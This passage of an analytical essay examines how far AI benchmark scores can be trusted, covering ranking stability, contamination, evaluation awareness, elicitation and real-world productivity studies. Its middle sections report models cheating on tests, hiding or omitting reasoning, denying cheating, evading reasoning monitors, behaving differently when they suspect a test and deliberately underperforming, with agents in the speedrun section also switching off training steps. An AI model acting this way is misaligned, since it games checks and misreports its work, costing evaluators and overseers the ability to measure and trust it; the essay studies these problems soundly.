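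Other benchmarks also leave room for choice. For example, a developer could try several scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and report only the best score. Missing results also make scores uncertain. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that passes 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it would pass.

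### Lower scores, same ranking

Computer-vision researchers competed throughout the 2010s to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They used the same public test images for years, so later models might have become good at those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test the same way as the old one. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

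Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. For the best models, that was equivalent to losing about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed, as four of the models show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | 0.62 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
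| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 0.50 |

PNASNet lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than AlexNet, a much older model, whereas later models should have lost the most if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as well as on the original test.

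However, the comparison of losses depends on the scale. In log-odds, PNASNet lost slightly more than AlexNet, so some overfitting is possible. But the drops in log-odds are all fairly similar, as a Rasch model would predict if the images had become harder by a fixed amount. On GSM8K, some model families lost several points and others lost none, which a change in difficulty cannot easily explain.

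### Can rankings survive when training data differ?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt generalizes from results like those for ImageNet. Models' scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but their rankings often do, so he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. They retrained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

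A stable ranking is enough to choose between two methods, but scaling laws and claims about the rate of progress depend on the size of the differences, which a ranking doesn't show.

Even stable rankings are harder to get with language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training images, so a higher rank usually meant a better method, while developers of language models each choose their own training data. Hardt accepts that this threatens the validity of rankings, since a worse model may rank higher if it was trained more heavily for the test.

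Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much preparing models for the type of task being tested affects benchmark scores. They do not consider this misconduct, because it can be done without showing a model any test questions. They compared 56 models trained before or after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices. With the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, including about 600,000 mathematics examples. This reduced the newer models' advantage to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

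Familiarity with the format seems to have mattered more than memorised answers. The newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then led by a large margin.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The newer models may have learned some real mathematics from practice problems, and the older ones may then have learned it from the fine-tuning. The newer models could therefore have been better at mathematics before fine-tuning, even though the scores were equal afterward.

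Preparing models equally also makes benchmarks rank them more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models as released, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average, ignoring ties. When they first fine-tuned every model for each benchmark, agreement rose to 88%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that needs no separate training data.

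These results support Hardt's view that benchmarks can rank language models consistently if the models are equally prepared, but it is less clear what the rankings measure. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 200, so the benchmarks may agree largely because they all rank bigger models higher. The method also measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, not how well it works now. They accept that ordinary testing remains useful for people who want to use a model as it is. Outsiders also can't apply the method to a commercial model unless the company lets them fine-tune it.

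Hardt also points out that when a ranking combines many benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a leaderboard uses each model's average rank on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join, coming last on the first two benchmarks but landing between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth there, its average rank becomes 2, and B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would prevent this, but benchmarks with a wider spread of scores would then count for more.

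## What does a score mean when the model cheats or recognises the test?

Like a student taking an exam, a capable AI agent can copy answers, behave better because it is being watched, or fail on purpose. Its score may therefore depend on how it treats the test as well as on the ability being measured. These problems come from what the model does during the test, unlike contamination and selective reporting, which come from what developers do before or after it. Fresh questions alone will not prevent a model from behaving in these ways.

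### Three scoring rules, three horizons

In June 2026 METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The 50% horizon, the human length of tasks that the model solves half the time, depended heavily on what METR did with those runs:

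| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, this gap equals more than 16 months of progress.

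To see what each scoring rule measures, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks. It solves 60 and fails 15 without cheating, and passes the other 25 by cheating. If cheating had been impossible, it would have solved 5 of those 25, so its success rate would have been 65%.

| Treatment of cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 60% |
| Drop the runs | 80% |
| Count as success | 85% |

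Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. An employer who rejects work done by cheating would want to know this, but the score mixes ability with obedience to the rules. If the next model has the same ability but never cheats, its score will rise, for example from 60% to 65%, which could look like progress in ability.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model passes by any means. This score depends on how secure the test is, so an evaluator could lower it by fixing flaws in the test software without changing the model. Finding those flaws takes skill, but METR did not choose its tasks to represent that skill. The human times also measure how long people take to do the task itself, so a horizon of 270 hours is partly a comparison of human work with an AI system's shortcuts.

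Dropping the runs where the model cheated means assuming that, working honestly, it would have done as well on those tasks as it did on comparable tasks where it didn't cheat. That would be reasonable if models cheated at random, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports evidence that they may cheat more severely when they are stuck. In the example, the model would have solved only 20% of the dropped attempts honestly, compared with 80% of the others.

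Cheating is also common on the long tasks that METR most needs. METR's earlier risk report, summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, found it in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In a Rasch model, the information one attempt gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task that the AI model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time, so about 13 attempts at the easier task give as much information as one attempt at the harder task.

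Dropping the runs left METR with no GPT-5.6 Sol data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

When evaluators can find the loophole, they can close it and run the task again. Anthropic did this for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card after a set-up with several agents solved 11 problems in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated the model's ability. But 11 problems are a small sample, and a model that cheats on a task because it is stuck may do much worse on the rerun.

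METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. It still used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. This is a reasonable use of convergent evidence, but a model can depart from the trend, and the scores came from the developer. OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

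### How common is cheating?

Every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in tests of hacking ability attempted it, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. Each task had rules about which systems and methods they could use, and nobody prompted them to cheat.

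AISI had another language model review the full record of each run and flag actions outside the rules. It adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so AISI describes the rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
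|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

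These rates count both successful and failed attempts. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. The finding therefore casts more doubt on scores that nobody has checked this way than on AISI's own.

Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for such checks. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules.

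Some newer models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which tested models in 25 scenarios. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other developers. The scenarios differed from AISI's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

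A low rate of detected cheating is only a proxy for honesty. METR warned in June that if future models showed much less misconduct, they might have learned to evade detection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes evidence from the model's actions more valuable than evidence from its reasoning, but it does not show that Gray Swan's result is wrong.

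### Can a model tell that it is taking a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activations.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gets 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The work builds on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

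Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell a test from real use, but not whether it would consider this unprompted. The result also depends on which questions are used. Needham and colleagues chose theirs because they worked well for one model, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set could lower another model's score by up to 0.08.

A model's written reasoning can show that it suspects a test without being asked, but only if it writes the suspicion down. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluation in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned evaluation much less often than GPT-5.5 did in tests by Apollo Research. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so.

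Internal measurements do not yet resolve this ambiguity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in the activations of each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the models rarely wrote that they were being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and what they wrote never exceeded 0.19. One measure is therefore a poor guide to the other, although both are called evaluation awareness.

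The internal signal may also reflect the format of a prompt. Benchmarks often use numbered options and tidy instructions, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to this structure. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar problem when they asked open models to classify prompts. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491, about chance, on a set that included real requests in benchmark format and test questions in casual language. The best open model still scored 0.622 on that set, so format does not fully explain the results.

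Studies also disagree about how much model size matters. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that awareness grows predictably with size. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07, and that training models to follow instructions mattered more. Both results could be right, because Chaudhary and colleagues measured internal signals while Nayan and colleagues asked the models.

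### When does recognition bias a score?

A test of conduct should show what a model does in ordinary use, so the result is biased if the model behaves differently during the test. A model may behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that a simulated action will hurt nobody.

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful. But the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards, so the model might have been just as careful without it. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered refusing, but went ahead because it guessed that the evaluators wanted it to.

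Experiments that change only the framing are more informative. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. Average compliance was 18.0% with no introduction, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Both introductions lowered compliance, so the models may have been reacting to the stakes rather than to the possibility of a test.

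There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering the internal signal of this awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do.

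A model's statements about being tested may be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a certain style more often during tests. When they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use. Test recognition already affects safety reviews. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being in a test.

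Developers can reduce the problem by testing models on material from real use. Transformer reports that OpenAI took real conversations with an older model and had GPT-5.6 Sol respond instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

A test of capability should show what a model can do when it tries. Recognising the test biases the score only if it leads the model to cheat, refuse or hold back. Recognising a mathematics test does not help a model do mathematics, just as an exam is still valid if the students know it is an exam. The risk of holding back is probably greatest in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score can lead to restrictions or further training.

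### Scores that are too low

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out the best a model can do, makes it look less capable. The causes include poor prompts, missing tools, too little computation and refusals. For example, Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model scored 88.8 alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9 when it could divide the work among several agents. The scaffold had a far larger effect on ARC-AGI-3.

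Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities because a model that refuses to write an attack scores the same as one that cannot. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute therefore tests models with some safety filters disabled. The results help show what a model could do for someone who gets around the filters, but they do not describe the product that ordinary customers use.

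A model's failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence that it can't do the task, so evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous capability need to show that they tried hard to elicit it.

Withheld effort is harder to rule out, because better prompts and tools may not help. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases in which a model underperformed after researchers gave it a context designed to make it do so. In 99.3% of them, the model discussed the evaluation in its reasoning, and replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer. This is good evidence that models can hold back, but it does not show how often they do so in ordinary tests. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, partly from an automated review of the model's reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*,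 2025). Such a review is less reassuring for models that write out less of their reasoning.

Results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that a low score can have several explanations. The model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and differences in content, refusals or elicitation could produce the same pattern. Evaluators could check by asking the model the same questions in forms that look more and less like a test. If it does better when the questions look like ordinary work, missing knowledge cannot fully explain its lower scores.

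## Do measured gains carry over to real work?

An employer who chooses an AI system by its benchmark score assumes that the score has criterion validity, meaning it predicts how useful the system will be at work. That prediction should be easier to check than whether a benchmark measures reasoning, because people can observe hours saved or software that a customer accepts. But researchers must choose which outcome to record, and each one is itself a proxy for useful work.

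### Developers who were slower with AI

Early experiments mostly found that AI tools help programmers a lot. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes two in which AI sped up coding tasks by 56% and 21%, but the tasks were artificial. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Studies of real work found gains of 14–51% in output, such as lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those numbers without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code.

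Becker and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR that avoided both problems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. The developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

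The effect of AI is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saves time.

| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work, so people's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor criterion. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so scores in that range evidently don't guarantee a gain in speed.

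Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and the rest were unclear. Many of these features are specific to the setting, where developers knew the code very well and projects had high standards. The trial therefore does not show that the same tools slow down programmers in general.

### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

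METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

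The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10% instead of 31%.

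Measuring time had also become difficult, because developers worked on other things while an agent was running. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad proxy for the real effect on productivity.

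The alternative designs have weaknesses too. METR could assign the same fixed tasks to everyone, but then developers would no longer be doing their own work. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none, but AI enthusiasts would be even less likely to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

### Would anyone accept the code?

A benchmark can also overstate usefulness when its grader accepts work that an employer would reject. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 problems from three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

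The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainer approval is therefore a noisy criterion. METR adjusted for this by dividing every approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose solutions maintainers approve 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI code for arbitrary reasons about as often as they reject good human code.

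After the adjustment, the automatic score averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate, and maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. Its small check supported this assumption, but OpenAI's audits found unfair tests in the benchmark, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

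The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the benchmark score improved but approvals hardly increased, as many solutions now passed the automatic tests and failed only on code quality.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Approval rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level and was reversed in one of the three projects. An earlier METR study is hard to compare with these results because it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and its code changes averaged over 500 lines instead of 17.

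The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Its result is therefore evidence against reading a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues", but weaker evidence about what the models could do with feedback or better prompting.

### Two tests of economically valuable work

Some newer benchmarks use tasks from paid work. Two examples from autumn 2025 are GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety.

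| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals based on their own work | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay |
| Range | 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy | Mostly design, video, audio, architecture, game development and data work |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation, who do not know which work is the AI's | Trained evaluators, who compare the AI's work with the freelancer's |
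| Criterion | The work is better than or as good as a professional's | A reasonable client would accept the work |
| GPT-5's first result | About 40% | Under 2% |

Two tests can measure the same ability even when their scores differ greatly, as an easy and a hard mathematics test can. Evaluators would check this by seeing whether the tests rank many models in the same order. But neither percentage can be the share of economically valuable work that GPT-5 could do, because both tests are presented as samples of such work and their scores differ by a factor of more than 20.

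Length probably accounts for only part of the difference. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, making a task four times as long would lower a success rate of 40% to about 14%. Projects in the Remote Labor Index often require video, drawings or 3D models, and one corrupt or missing file can make a project unacceptable. GDPval's tasks involve more of the documents, spreadsheets and slides that language models handle well, and they come with clear instructions and the files the model needs.

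The Vals benchmark tests agents on finance, coding, legal and tax tasks and weights each sector by its share of US GDP. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. Weighting the sectors by GDP is not evidence that the tasks represent the work people do in them.

### What AI companies see in their own research

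By late 2026, AI companies were publishing data on how their own staff used agents. For October, OpenAI reported a success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March, and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 13%. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, because nobody timed a person doing the same work.

In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI explains how it obtained such figures. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes these tasks measures what researchers and agents achieve together.

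The mix of tasks may also have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate. The rates overstate progress if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, and understate it if they have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

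Google's data cover all code changes, including those people made themselves. The Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* says that AI writes over 75% of production code at Google DeepMind, but staff delegated only 11.9% of changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found no significant acceleration, also concludes that humans remain involved even where AI has automated some components. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, so it partly depends on the kind of judgment that misled the developers in METR's trial.

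On Anthropic's scale of autonomy, AI "leads" if it can do most of a task from a general instruction with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that no area of work had reached full autonomy.

| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete | 23% | 46% |
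| Google DeepMind | Code changes that staff delegate entirely | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Anthropic | Measured research and development work that AI leads | Under 1% | 26% |

All three measures rose, but nobody can use them to rank the companies. A company that delegates only easy tasks would score well on OpenAI's measure and poorly on Google's.

The amount of code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses standard economic models to argue that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. One common model raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If research output depended equally on code and other work, both powers would be one half, and eight times the code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa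 assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines for the same purpose, useful code has increased only fourfold, and the model gives a factor of two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's argument.

### Do the company data contradict the time horizon?

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. Benchmark extrapolations imply 80% horizons (the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time) more than 30 times longer than those on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. Naam attributes this gap to selection bias, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

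As noted earlier, the difference between newcomers and experts may explain part of the gap in length. The claim about growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates illustrates this. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's type of curve to each month gives:

| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
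| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

With only two data points for each month, these numbers are very rough, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.8 in the same period. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly, and its 80% horizon hardly grew. The company data are therefore poor evidence against rapid growth in what agents can sometimes do, but better evidence that their reliability on real work has lagged.

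Evidence also suggests that AI can speed up research considerably while failing at many tasks. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's judgment that AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam mentions the finding too, but also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to more spending and other inputs. The speedup is compatible with the failures, because an agent that needs occasional correction can still save a researcher hours.

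### Comparing AI and people by cost

METR has also proposed the expenditure horizon, which uses money instead of time. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500 spent. An agent achieves 1% with the first $1,000, but then finds few further improvements and has reached only 1.2% after $3,000. People would also achieve 1.2% with $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, people would reach 4%, while the agent might still be near 1.2%.

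METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* reports that METR estimated the cost of human work from interviews with two leading contributors and from an AI model's estimates. Both gave about 16 hours per 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

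The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but considered most of them just changes to settings. In some runs the agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

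This is closer to research than a test with right and wrong answers, since it rewards partial progress and counts the cost of failed experiments. But it covers one heavily optimised program, and METR considers the estimate of human cost very uncertain. If that estimate averages over earlier improvements that were easier to find, it understates what people would now have to spend, so the agents' estimated horizons are too low. METR did not test Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything newer. The agents also worked alone, so the result provides little evidence about how much they help a researcher who decides when to use them.

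### Why are the gains smaller than the scores suggest?

Slow adoption could explain why a capable model has little effect on the economy, and inexperience may have affected METR's first trial, where only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Neither can explain the results at OpenAI, where agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of these agents a day in October at list prices, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that more than two thirds ran at least four at once.

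Measured gains may fail to carry over because models mainly learn work that a computer can check. If so, agents should be better at programming than at less clear-cut tasks. The maintainers' complaints about code quality fit this explanation, and so do the useless evaluations that models designed for METR. OpenAI's breakdown fits it less well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or the classifier may have judged them more leniently.

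Unreliability can cancel the benefit of a capable agent if its mistakes take too long to find. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent gets it right 46% of the time, and the person starts from scratch whenever the agent fails.

| Time to check the agent's work | Average human time per task | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.1 hours | 29% less |
| 2 hours | 3.6 hours | 21% more |

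The same success rate can save a lot of time or slow work down, depending on how long the output takes to check. Checking time is a plausible reason why benchmark scores predict usefulness poorly, and most benchmarks do not record it. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI can look finished but contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction.

More reliable agents would not close the whole gap between benchmark results and real work if the benchmark leaves out part of the job. SWE-bench does not measure whether the code fits the project, and almost no benchmark measures the choice of what to work on. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, researchers in one area described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one of them credited the agent with key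 insights. A model could contribute more such ideas without any change in its scores on these benchmarks.
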